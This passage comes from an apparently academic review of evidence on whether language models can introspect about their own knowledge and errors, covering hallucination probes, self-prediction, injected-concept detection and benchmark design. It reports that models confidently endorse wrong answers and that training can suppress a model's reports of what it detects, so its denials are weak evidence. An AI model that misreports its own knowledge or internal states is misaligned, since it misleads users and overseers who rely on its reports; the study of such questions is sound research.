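Testing only on questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong therefore handicaps the outside probe. Ashuach and colleagues say this selection prevents the outside probe from using its own model's correctness as a substitute for the target's, but it also penalizes the probe for doing so, because the two are always opposite on these questions. They were right not to train probes on these questions alone, because an outside probe could then have learned to predict the target's errors from its own model's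 successes.

A self-advantage could even appear for a target whose states contain nothing private. Suppose only the outsider has a private signal about what it knows. The outsider's probe learns to rely on that signal, because the signal works on 80 per cent of the training questions, and then scores below 0.5 on the disagreements. The target's self-probe uses only the general difficulty of the questions and scores about 0.5, which is higher only because the private signal misleads the outsider's probe.

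The size of the handicap in practice is unclear. Suppose an outside probe ranked its own model's errors with an AUROC of 0.75, using a signal unrelated to the target except through the agreement between the models. It would score 0.25 on the disagreements, but the actual outside probes scored between 0.48 and 0.56. They seem to have relied mostly on cues that apply to both models, such as a name's obscurity, though a misleading signal from their own model and helpful information about the target's weak subjects could also have cancelled each other out. Still, the self-advantages are so small that even a slight handicap would explain them.

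Ashuach and colleagues discuss a different objection, that disagreements are just harder questions that self-probes happen to handle better. They reply that harder questions should affect all probes equally, whereas outside probes "degrade substantially" and self-probes keep an advantage. The AUROCs in the table make this reply less convincing. Where we can calculate both scores, self-probes fell nearly as much as outside probes, by 0.17 to 0.28 compared with 0.19 to 0.28.

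The self-advantage is still evidence for the third premise. Each of the three models' probes beat the best outsider at predicting its own model's errors. If hidden states contained only information that every model has, the best explanation for a probe's advantage would be that its model represents the questions better. That can't explain all three results, because the models can't each be generally better than the other two. At least some of the models' states must therefore contain something specific to the model. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the difference comes from the target's private signal and how much from the outsider's.

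A third model could make the comparison fairer. Researchers could choose questions on which the target and model C disagree, then compare the target's self-probe with a probe on model B. On each question, B must agree with either the target or C. If it agreed with each equally often, its knowledge would neither help nor hinder its probe. Ashuach and colleagues already have the three models needed.

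Even a self-advantage found in a fair comparison may come from familiarity with the subject of the question. A model trained on more text about a singer than its peers were could recognise her name more strongly and also answer more questions about her correctly. When Ashuach and colleagues gave the targets only the names and nouns from each question, probes kept 54 per cent of their above-chance AUROC on Mintaka, 75 per cent on TriviaQA and 74 per cent on HotpotQA. They ran this test on full sets, so the results don't show whether the self-advantage on disagreements also comes from names.

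### Predicting one's own words

Binder and colleagues found a much larger self-advantage when they asked models to predict their own output. For example, a model might complete a sentence that begins "Early in 1931, the". In a separate conversation, it must say what the second character of its completion would be if it were given that prompt. In other tests, it predicts whether its answer would be an even number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model can't write out any reasoning before it predicts.

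They trained each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then trained other models on the same examples. Six datasets served for training and six others for testing. The accuracies on the test datasets were:

| Target | Predicts itself | The other model predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Llama and GPT-4o each predict themselves better than the other model does, so GPT-4o's greater general ability can't explain the advantage. More training data didn't eliminate it either. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2 per cent, with little improvement after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, had an advantage of only 0.8 points over the other models.

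In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and trained it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed its responses to other prompts. They gave it no new examples of self-prediction, but its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time. If it had only memorised facts about itself, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour better.

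These results differ from those on errors partly because Binder and colleagues chose models that behave differently on the tasks. Two models may both be right or both be wrong about the capital of Germany and still write different second characters. When they do, a model trying to predict the other's output gets little help from knowing what it would write itself.

The advantage did not extend to harder tasks. When models predicted the main character of a story they would write, the length of a response or the sentiment of a film review, they did no better than always guessing the most common outcome. Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time when predicting whether it would change its answer if the user asked "Are you sure?", while GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5 per cent of the time.

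Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves by computing the answer they would give and then reading off its second character. This would explain why the models fail on long responses, which they can't compute in a single step. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that self-simulation gives a model an advantage over outsiders without requiring it to monitor its internal processes. GPT-4o can't run the computation that Llama runs just by processing the prompt.

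*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that differences in training data or design could also produce such an advantage. It requires a model's reports to predict that model's own word probabilities better than they predict those of a nearly identical model. In Lindsey's account of this criticism, models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and every model is most similar to itself. Being the same model had no additional effect. Lindsey accepts that models model themselves better than they model others, but does not think this shows awareness of their own processing.

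Later results are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge yes-or-no claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. A model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as one trained on its own. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's written explanation of its own behaviour helped others predict that behaviour more than explanations by outside models did, even when the outside models were stronger. Some of this advantage may come from models' access to their own written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which produce no separate reasoning.

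In the result most relevant to hallucinations, which Binder and colleagues report in an appendix, most models did no better than the simple baseline at predicting whether their own answer to a question would be correct. Unlike the second character of an answer, which depends only on the model, correctness also depends on the world. Falcon could predict by simulating itself that it would give 1984 as Peter I's place of birth, but it would still need some sign that 1984 was wrong. Binder and colleagues suggest that the probability the model gives to its answer could be such a sign.

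## What the internal signal stands for and whether the model uses it

The small self-advantages that Ashuach and colleagues found suggest that hidden states contain something specific to the model. This signal could reflect whether an answer is true, whether the model would stand by it, or only whether the model has recalled anything about the subject. The fourth premise also requires that the model use the signal, which these results don't establish.

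### Wrong answers that the model endorses

A model that answers correctly usually also outputs "Yes" when asked whether its answer is correct, so a probe trained to predict correctness may instead be learning to predict the model's verdict. Lu (2026) tested whether probes predict correctness or this verdict in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*.

Lu had models answer questions and then, in a separate prompt, judge whether their own answers were correct. In one example, the model calculates 14 × 14 as 197. The correct answer is 196, but the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.86. Combining correctness with the model's verdict gives four groups, shown here with invented numbers of answers:

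| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A: 90 | B: 10 |
| Wrong answer | C: 30 | D: 70 |

Suppose a probe detects the model's verdict perfectly but detects nothing about truth. It ranks 70 × 90 = 6,300 of the 10,000 pairs of a wrong and a right answer correctly and 30 × 10 = 300 incorrectly. The other 3,400 are ties, so its AUROC is (6,300 + 1,700) / 10,000 = 0.80. Yet in the 40 conflict cases, it ranks the 30 wrong answers that the model endorses, such as 197, as safer than the 10 right answers that the model rejects, which is the reverse of how a truth detector would rank them.

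Lu looked for such conflicts in four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using math problems and film questions whose answers are actors' names. Lu took the hidden states from the last token of the answer, before asking the model for a verdict.

Lu first computed a direction from the correctness labels alone, by subtracting the average hidden state for wrong answers from the average for right ones. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did the same with hidden states from before the answer. Lu then tested the direction computed from mathematics on films, and the one computed from films on mathematics. In all eight tests, the direction tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. The AUROC for that ordering was between 0.567 and 0.874, whereas a truth detector would have scored below 0.5.

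A simplified version of Lu's mathematical model shows how a direction can follow verdicts that nobody used to fit it. Let o be +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let s be +1 for an endorsed answer and −1 for a rejected one. Suppose the hidden state is

x = a·o·u + b·s·v,

where u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1, and a and b are the sizes of the two effects. With the invented numbers, s averages 0.8 among right answers and −0.4 among wrong ones. Subtracting the averages gives

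w = 2a·u + 1.2b·v.

Right answers get endorsed more often than wrong ones, so the direction w partly reflects the verdict. The score of an endorsed error along w minus that of a rejected right answer is 2.4b² − 4a², so the error scores higher when b is more than about 1.3 times a.

Lu then separated the two effects. If μ is the average hidden state of a group, the self-judgement direction compares endorsed answers with rejected ones, and the correctness direction compares right answers with wrong ones:

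W_self = ½[(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)]

W_correct = ½[(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)].

The table shows how well each direction predicted its own label on conflict cases in the other domain.

| Model | Self-judgement, maths to films | Correctness, maths to films | Self-judgement, films to maths | Correctness, films to maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.750 | 0.300 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.823 | 0.222 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
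| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.708 | 0.286 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.928 | 0.167 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

The self-judgement direction transferred in every case. The correctness direction did worse than chance, which means it still tended to give higher scores to answers the model endorsed. The pattern held when Lu compared right and wrong answers to the same question, and when Lu corrected for answer length and probability. It also held when Lu applied the directions to MMLU and TruthfulQA, where Lu supplied the answers for the models to judge.

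The correctness direction mostly failed in its own domain too, so it would be misleading to call this a failure of transfer. On new questions from the same domain, it predicted correctness above chance on conflict cases in only one of eight tests. One possible reason is that a yes-or-no verdict is too coarse to separate correctness from endorsement. If a model endorses its right answers with a probability of 0.99 and its wrong ones with 0.80, the direction that separates them may partly measure how strongly the model endorses an answer. It would then favour endorsed errors on conflict cases.

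The sample is also unusual. Lu drew eight answers per question and kept only questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, then picked one of each. Both verdicts had to be confident, meaning that the probability of "Yes" was at most 0.3 or at least 0.7. That left between 249 and 2,146 conflict answers for each model and domain. Because of this selection, the results don't show how common such conflicts are in ordinary use. They also don't rule out that a more flexible probe could find a signal of truth.

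These results weaken the claim that probes detect truth. A probe with a high AUROC that transfers well between subjects may still miss errors that the model rates as true with high confidence, and the user would then get no warning from either the probe or the model.

The same results are more encouraging for self-knowledge. The hidden state predicted the model's verdict on its answer before the model was asked for it, as we would expect if the model assessed the answer internally and then reported the result. A model can assess itself and still be wrong, as a person can. However, Lu points out that the signal may reflect commitment to an answer rather than a check of it. The verdict could also rest on how fluent the answer is, which another model could judge from the text.

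### Errors that look like successful recall

Some errors may be hard to detect because the model produces them in much the same way as right answers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of errors. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with Portland. The same model may write that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, when he was born in Honolulu. Obama's name often appears near Chicago in the training text, and that association leads to both this error and the right answer about where he studied.

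Cheang and colleagues call the Portland answer an unassociated hallucination and the Chicago answer an associated one. To sort errors into these types, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its next-token predictions changed. They counted an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Of LLaMA-3-8B's 8,787 errors, 1,406 were associated.

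They then tested how well several signals separated each type of error from right answers. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA:

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on attention to the subject's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

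Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the result is true. An overall AUROC can obscure this. If one probe achieved both scores in the top row, its AUROC on all of LLaMA's errors would be 0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93 = 0.89, because only 16 per cent of the errors are associated. Associated errors make up a larger share for well-known subjects, which people are most likely to ask about, so the probe would be least reliable there.

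Page views contain no information about LLaMA, yet they come within 0.06 of the best probe on unassociated errors, so much of what the probe detects there could be how famous the subject is. On associated errors, page views are useless but the best probe still reaches 0.69, so the hidden states contain some information that page views don't.

Cheang and colleagues' method of sorting errors partly guarantees their result. They selected associated errors for depending strongly on the subject's name, as right answers do, and then found that these errors resemble right answers. They acknowledge this for the attention results. As a separate check, they altered the hidden states at the name and at the last token, and each change strongly affected both right answers and associated errors.

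They also fine-tuned LLaMA to act on the difference, training it to decline 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, it declined 82 per cent of those that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28 per cent of those that had led to associated errors and 29.5 per cent of those it had previously answered correctly. The model had learned to decline when it recalled little, but it was no more likely to decline a question like the one about Obama's birthplace than one it had answered correctly. Training it to decline associated errors instead worked poorly, and it declined 33 per cent of new questions that had led to errors of that type.

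Many of the errors that models endorsed in Lu's study may be associated errors. A model that has recalled a strong link between Obama and Chicago may endorse a wrong answer on much the same internal basis as a right one. This is only a guess, because Lu did not sort errors by how the models produced them.

### Why a readable signal may go unused

A probe can decode information that has no effect on the model's output. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the output depends only on h₁. If h₂ is high for right answers and low for wrong ones, a probe can reach an AUROC of 1 by reading h₂. Setting h₂ to zero wouldn't change the model's output, even though the probe could no longer tell right answers from wrong ones.

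Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, examined the related problem that a probe can learn a task largely by itself. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the internal states of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task, which gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the tags were random, a probe could learn them only by memorising each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

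| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes did equally well on grammar, but the network did almost as well on random tags. Its 97.3 per cent accuracy on grammar is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo's states represent grammar. Reducing the network's hidden units from 1,000 to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on grammar.

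A hallucination probe could have its own control task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses AUROC to measure the selectivity of probes on states from different positions in a model's reasoning. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, so a probe can learn only how often each position succeeds. Probes trained on the real labels scored higher than this control by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. Similarly, if hallucination labels were shuffled within each subject domain, a probe could learn only each domain's error rate.

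Low selectivity doesn't always mean that the probe learned the task itself instead of reading the information from the model's representation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method reached 74.5 per cent on random tags, which would make it the least selective by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't contain information useful for a random task. For example, a representation that clearly identifies each word makes random tags for words easier to learn.

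Control tasks also don't show whether the model uses the information. In the two-number example, the probe could be perfectly selective even if h₂ had no effect on the output. Lu also cites Hewitt and Liang and *Probing Classifiers* (2021) for the point that successful decoding doesn't identify which variable a probe has found. To test for use, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the output changes, or set a task in which using the signal would make a difference. Lu did neither with the self-judgement direction and names such interventions as a next step.

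### Recognising a name

The best evidence that a model uses a signal relevant to factual knowledge comes from *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024), which tested models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Most of the results come from the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2.

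To find the signal, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, one feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men" but not to Michael Jordan or *12 Angry Men*. The same features distinguished known from unknown names for all four types of name.

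Ferrando and colleagues then changed the features in the chat version of the model, which sometimes declines to answer. On 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the "unknown" feature in the 2-billion-parameter model raised the refusal rate to almost 100 per cent. The same change could also make the model decline a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature made refusals slightly less common, and in one example the model invented facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

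Strengthening the feature meant adding a vector about twice as long as the hidden state. Such an extreme change shows that the feature can cause refusals, but not that it normally does. Ferrando and colleagues also ran a more convincing test, in which they altered the model's weights so that no part of the model could write along the "unknown" direction. Refusals fell sharply, so the model seems to rely on this direction when it declines to answer.

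This is evidence for the fourth premise, and it concerns knowledge of facts. But a model can recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about the person. If it recognised Obama but got his birthplace wrong, the "known" feature would still favour answering. Ferrando and colleagues also asked Gemma directly whether it was sure that it knew a name. It leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown names, and changing the features shifted its reply only a little. The signal thus had much more effect on whether the model answered than on what it reported about its own knowledge.

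They looked separately for a feature that predicted errors when the model did answer. In Gemma 2B, the best one had an AUROC of 0.732 when read before the answer began. In ordinary text, it responded to phrases about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. The refusal experiments used the name-recognition features, so those experiments don't show that this feature influences the model's answers.

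### Choosing when to hand over a question

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) tested whether models use an internal signal of uncertainty, without looking inside them or asking how confident they were. In the Delegate Game, a model first sees how well a teammate did on earlier questions. It then answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate, aiming for as many correct team answers as possible. A model that could sense its own uncertainty would do best by answering the questions it knew and delegating the rest.

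The questions came from GPQA, a set of hard science problems, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Ackerman used a multiple-choice and a short-answer version of each. Each model had already answered all the questions in an ordinary test, so Ackerman could check whether it tended to keep the ones it had got right.

A model could also delegate just because a question looks hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for the question's subject, answer type, length and share of non-alphabetic characters and, for GPQA, human difficulty ratings. Where token probabilities were available, the controls also included the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

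With these controls, many models still tended to keep the questions they had got right rather than delegate them, but the partial correlation never exceeded 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. That is at most 9 per cent of the variation left after the controls. Correctness is a rather poor measure of a model's confidence, so Ackerman also used entropy, which measures how evenly the model spread its probability over the possible answers. For the best model, entropy had a partial correlation of nearly 0.5 with the decision to delegate. Newer models generally did better, but the newest in the study date from August 2025.

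The models were not good at the game. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 ever raised the team's score above what the better partner would have achieved alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. Models often relied on misleading cues. For example, several delegated questions with numerical answers more often, even though they did better than average on those questions.

The main objection is that Ackerman could control only for known cues. A remaining cue, such as an obscure name, would make a question hard for many models and could affect both the earlier answer and the decision to delegate. Ackerman also notes that developers may have trained some models on which kinds of question they answer badly, in which case delegation would reflect their track record rather than introspection. Controlling for another model's results on the same questions would help to remove difficulty that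 models share.

Still, this is some of the most relevant evidence on factual uncertainty, because the model itself decides whether to answer or delegate, without a trained probe. Some models also succeeded when they could output only "answer" or "delegate", so they didn't need to begin an answer and react to what they had written.

Ackerman's Second Chance Game, like the experiments of Binder and colleagues, tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer, not whether it can tell that the answer is wrong. The model receives a question from the earlier test, without its previous answer, and is told to choose a different answer because the previous one was wrong. It can reliably do this only if it can work out what it would have answered. To account for changes that happen by chance, Ackerman compared the results with those from a prompt saying only that the response had been lost. Three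 OpenAI models changed their answers more often than chance, random guessing or added noise could explain, but the best results were only about half of what perfect self-prediction would give.

### Detecting an injected concept

Other experiments use internal states unrelated to factual uncertainty. Lindsey inserted concepts into the hidden states of Claude models and asked the models whether they noticed anything. To make an "all caps" concept, for instance, Lindsey subtracted a model's activations on a comparison text from its activations on text in capital letters. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, and added this difference to its hidden states in only some trials.

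In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. It did so before writing anything that could have revealed the concept. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 detected and named concepts in about 20 per cent of trials when Lindsey injected them at a suitable layer and strength. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

This design has an advantage over studies of uncertainty because the researchers decide what is in the hidden state. On injection trials, the text gives no clue to the concept, so a correct report must depend on the altered state. But the alteration is artificial, and a model that can detect a foreign pattern in its activations may still be unable to detect that it doesn't know where Peter I was born.

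*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies how open models detect injections, mainly using Gemma3-27B and 500 concepts. With the standard prompt, this model never reported an injection when there was none. This result was less robust than the abstract suggests, since false alarms rose when the prompt hinted at what an injection feels like or omitted the explanation of the experiment.

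A single push towards "Yes" can't account for all of the model's detection of concepts. To test this explanation, the researchers took the direction that best distinguished detected from undetected concepts and swapped the two groups' values along it. Detection of the easily detected concepts fell from 66.1 to 39.0 per cent. Swapping everything except that direction also lowered it, to 44.4 per cent. The researchers trace detection to early features that respond to the disturbance and suppress later ones that would otherwise produce "No".

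The ability appeared only after certain kinds of training. Gemma's base version, which had learned only to continue text, reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there was one. OLMo-3.1-32B could first tell the two cases apart after training on pairs of better and worse responses.

Training can also hide the ability. When the researchers removed the direction associated with refusals from Gemma, detection at a fairly low injection strength rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. So a model's denial that it notices anything is weak evidence that it can't. The same may be true of a model that always claims to be sure of its answers, but these experiments did not test that.

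*Can LLMs Introspect?* suggests that a model that detects an injection may notice only that something is unusual, not that anyone has altered its internal states. The paper adds a condition in which the researchers inject nothing but include an instruction such as "You are obsessed with X" in the prompt. In this condition, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injection when their only other option was to report nothing unusual. When they could also choose "manipulated prompt", Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma-3-27B also failed with three options, although it had largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two.

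This undermines the claim that the models recognise interventions as interventions, but it doesn't rule out introspection. As the paper acknowledges, a system could monitor the content of its own states without knowing what caused them. For example, a person can notice a tune stuck in their head without knowing where they heard it.

### When the input is enough

*Can LLMs Introspect?* also re-examines experiments that asked models to predict labels derived from their own hidden states. In one, Llama-3.1-8B was given sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", each with a label that depended on the hidden state the sentence had produced, and then predicted the labels of new sentences. Simple classifiers did as well as the model or better using only the input embeddings, the numbers that represent the words before the network processes them. Success at this task therefore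 need not reflect introspection, even though the labels come from inside the model.

In a further test, the researchers shuffled the sentences' moral labels, trained a probe on the shuffled labels and used the probe's output as the new target. This target still came from the hidden states but no longer matched the meaning of the sentences, and the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the most common label. The model had therefore probably relied on meaning in the original test. The result is weaker evidence that the model can't access its own states, because introspection might cover only states that matter to the model's processing, not an arbitrary direction chosen by a researcher.

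*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion, reporting that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they tend to respond. Its benchmark is meant to separate self-modelling from what outsiders could infer. This access is closer to the self-prediction that Binder and colleagues studied than to knowing whether an answer is true.

One experiment that *Can LLMs Introspect?* re-examines does concern facts. The models read prompts that contradicted something they had learned, for example by giving evidence that Rome is the capital of France. The researchers had measured from the hidden states how strongly each model held to Paris and how strongly it leaned towards Rome, and had sorted each measurement into three levels. The models then had to predict these levels from examples. A classifier that saw only the names "France" and "Rome" did at least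 as well:

| Model and belief | Model's own accuracy | Classifier using two names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B, learned answer | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3-70B, contradicting answer | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3-27B, learned answer | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3-27B, contradicting answer | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The researchers suspect that the classifier detects how common the names are, because models recall facts about common names better. The models may have used the same cue, so their success is not evidence of introspection.

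## What a benchmark must show to support a claim of introspective access

The inference from a high AUROC to self-awareness depends on four premises. Each can fail even if the ones before it hold, so a benchmark has to test each one separately.

| Claim | Data needed | Comparison | Result that supports it | Result that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The probe is a useful predictor of the model's errors. | The model's own answers to questions that are new to the probe | Chance | The AUROC is well above 0.5. | The AUROC is close to 0.5. |
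| It does better than the texts alone could. | The same questions, with domain labels | The best text-only predictor, with and without the hidden states | Hidden states raise the AUROC within domains and in new domains. | Hidden states add next to nothing. |
| The extra information concerns this model. | Several models' answers and hidden states for the same questions | Probes on other models' states, trained on the same labels | Each model's own probe wins where the models' knowledge differs. | Outside probes do equally well there. |
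| The model itself uses the information. | The model's own verdicts, or its choices to answer or decline | An outsider with the same text, and the same model with the signal altered | The model beats the outsider, and altering the signal changes its verdicts. | The outsider does equally well, or altering the signal changes nothing. |

Failing to find a difference doesn't by itself refute a claim, because a small study can easily miss a real advantage. Refuting the claim requires a confidence interval that excludes any advantage large enough to matter.

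The text comparison depends on how good the text-only predictor is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* examined 412 attempts in which the model had not stated an answer after 48 tokens. Simple features predicted the eventual outcome with an AUROC of 0.515, and adding hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.243 (confidence interval 0.129 to 0.365). Hidden states therefore seem to add information beyond those features, although only 45 of the answers were wrong. But the paper concludes that, across questions, hidden states don't outperform every text-only predictor.

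Disagreement subsets handicap the outside probe, which is a drawback when testing the claim about this particular model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how models predict their own behaviour, suggests another target. In one experiment, a model learns to predict how much more or less often it would answer "Yes" than other models do on average, so a prediction that would fit any model gets no credit. For factual questions, the target could be the model's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the share of other models that got the question right. If four out of five other models answer correctly, the target is 0.2 when the model is right and −0.8 when it is wrong. The model that supplies the outside probe should not be among the five, since its knowledge would then affect the target.

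### Testing whether the model uses the signal

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, provides a good model for the last comparison, although the experiment has nothing to do with facts. Ferrara altered part of a model's internal computation and asked the model whether anything had changed. The experiment had four controls:

- sham trials with no alteration, so that always answering "yes" earns nothing
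- random alterations meant to disrupt the output equally, so that noticing general damage earns nothing
- a text-only observer that sees only the visible output
- a model fine-tuned to report such alterations, which shows that the test can register success.

The fine-tuned model got all 200 of its trials right. Eight ordinary open models, with up to 15 billion parameters, had a pooled AUROC of 0.5007. Yet a linear probe on the hidden states detected the alterations with 95.8 per cent accuracy in one model and 75.0 per cent in another, so those states contained information that the models' answers didn't reflect.

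The yes-or-no answers may understate what the models detected. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer in every usable trial, which makes the AUROC exactly 0.5 whatever happened inside the model. But its stated confidence in that answer distinguished altered trials from sham ones with an AUROC of 0.647. A benchmark should therefore record graded confidence as well as the yes-or-no answer. Ferrara managed to match the random alterations properly in only one of the eight models.

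A hallucination benchmark could use the same controls. Researchers would alter the signal that predicts errors, then separately alter a random direction enough to disrupt the output equally, and check whether only the first change affects the model's verdicts. They would also compare those verdicts with those of another model given the same question and answer, much as Song and colleagues had models judge the temperature of a sentence that another model had written.

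The signal the model uses must also be specific to that model. Gemma seems to use name recognition when it declines to answer, but many models would recognise the same names. Combining that result with a self-advantage from a different signal would not establish introspective access.

### What the dataset has to contain

Many existing datasets can support only the claim that a probe is a useful predictor. To test all four claims, a dataset needs the following:

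1. Each question has one right answer that stays right, so a probe can't gain by predicting gaps in the answer key.
2. The tested model writes the answers, and the researchers keep refusals separate from errors.
3. People check the labels, especially where two models disagree, because marking errors make up a larger share of those cases.
4. Every question has a tag for its domain and its type, so that researchers can compare answers within groups.
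5. At least three models answer the same questions under the same prompt, and the researchers release the results and hidden states for each question.

A benchmark should also include several answers per question, or the probabilities of the possible answers, because a predictor may detect only hesitation between answers. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) fine-tuned ten open models to forecast their accuracy on multiple-choice questions and read out the forecasts with a linear probe. Before training, the models' stated confidence correlated at 0.04 with accuracy on held-out topics. After training, the correlation was 0.73.

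Yax and colleagues then compared the forecasts with output consistency, which is high when a model puts most of its probability on one option, whether right or wrong. For Qwen3.5-9B on new medical topics, the forecasts correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model often forecast success on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, the forecasts correlated more strongly with accuracy than with consistency, perhaps because the test questions were much closer to the training questions.

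The consistency of a model's answers is a fact about the model, so a forecast based on it could pass a test for model-side information and still miss the errors that the model makes every time. A benchmark should therefore report a separate AUROC for consistent errors. The study also illustrates why successful forecasting doesn't show that a model uses the information when it answers. The fine-tuned networks could no longer answer the questions, so one network answered and a modified one forecast the result.

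### Teaching each fact to one copy only

Researchers could approximate the two copies that each know half the facts, starting with one open model and a few thousand fictional people.

1. Write several facts about each person, such as a birthplace, an employer and a favourite teacher. Ask the untrained model every question and discard any that it gets right.
2. For each fact, toss one coin for copy A and another for copy B to decide which of them will learn it.
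3. Train each copy on varied texts that contain its facts, mixed with ordinary web text. Where a copy must not learn a fact, give it an equally long text about the same person that leaves the fact out.
4. Ask both copies every question, mark the answers and save the hidden states.
5. Train the probes on questions about some of the people and test them on questions about the others.

Separate coin tosses ensure that what copy B has learned carries no information about what copy A has learned. If B instead knew exactly what A didn't, a probe could predict A's errors perfectly from B's successes. With separate tosses, the question text and B's hidden states should both give an AUROC of about 0.5, so no disagreement subset is needed. If a probe on A's own hidden states scored well above that, it would have detected something about A.

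Tossing a coin for each fact, rather than for each person, means that both copies read about everyone and differ only in the facts they learn. If the copies learned about different people, a probe could just detect which names were familiar. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), models trained on invented biographies gave confident wrong answers about people they had never encountered, but they were less confident than they were about people in their training data.

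In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026), untrained models already answered between 3.8 and 6.0 per cent of questions about supposedly new facts correctly, so the benchmark must discard some questions. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) found that a model can learn a fact and still fail to produce it when the request takes a different form, so the labels must come from the model's answers rather than the coin tosses.

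Training can also damage a model's existing knowledge. *How do language models learn facts?* reports that models rapidly lost old knowledge when they learned about new people, and *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) tracks this loss by setting aside facts that the model reliably knew. The same check would show whether one copy had lost more knowledge than the other.

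Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) created suitable materials in *FictionalQA*. They had GPT-4o invent events and write news articles, blog posts and other documents about them, along with questions and answers. They flagged the questions that GPT-4o could not answer without the documents. When training other models, they kept the fiction to 5 per cent of the text because higher shares seemed to produce word-for-word memorisation instead of usable knowledge. They warn that some of their results could come from models learning the style of the fiction rather than its facts.

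No published study seems to have combined all these steps, but some have used parts of the design. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) taught a model some invented facts and withheld others. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) trained two models on different sets of invented biographies, one of which included contradictions, and moved activations between the models. *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025) used invented diaries to test whether a model recalls the right number of entries by each author. None of these studies compared probes for predicting a model's errors.

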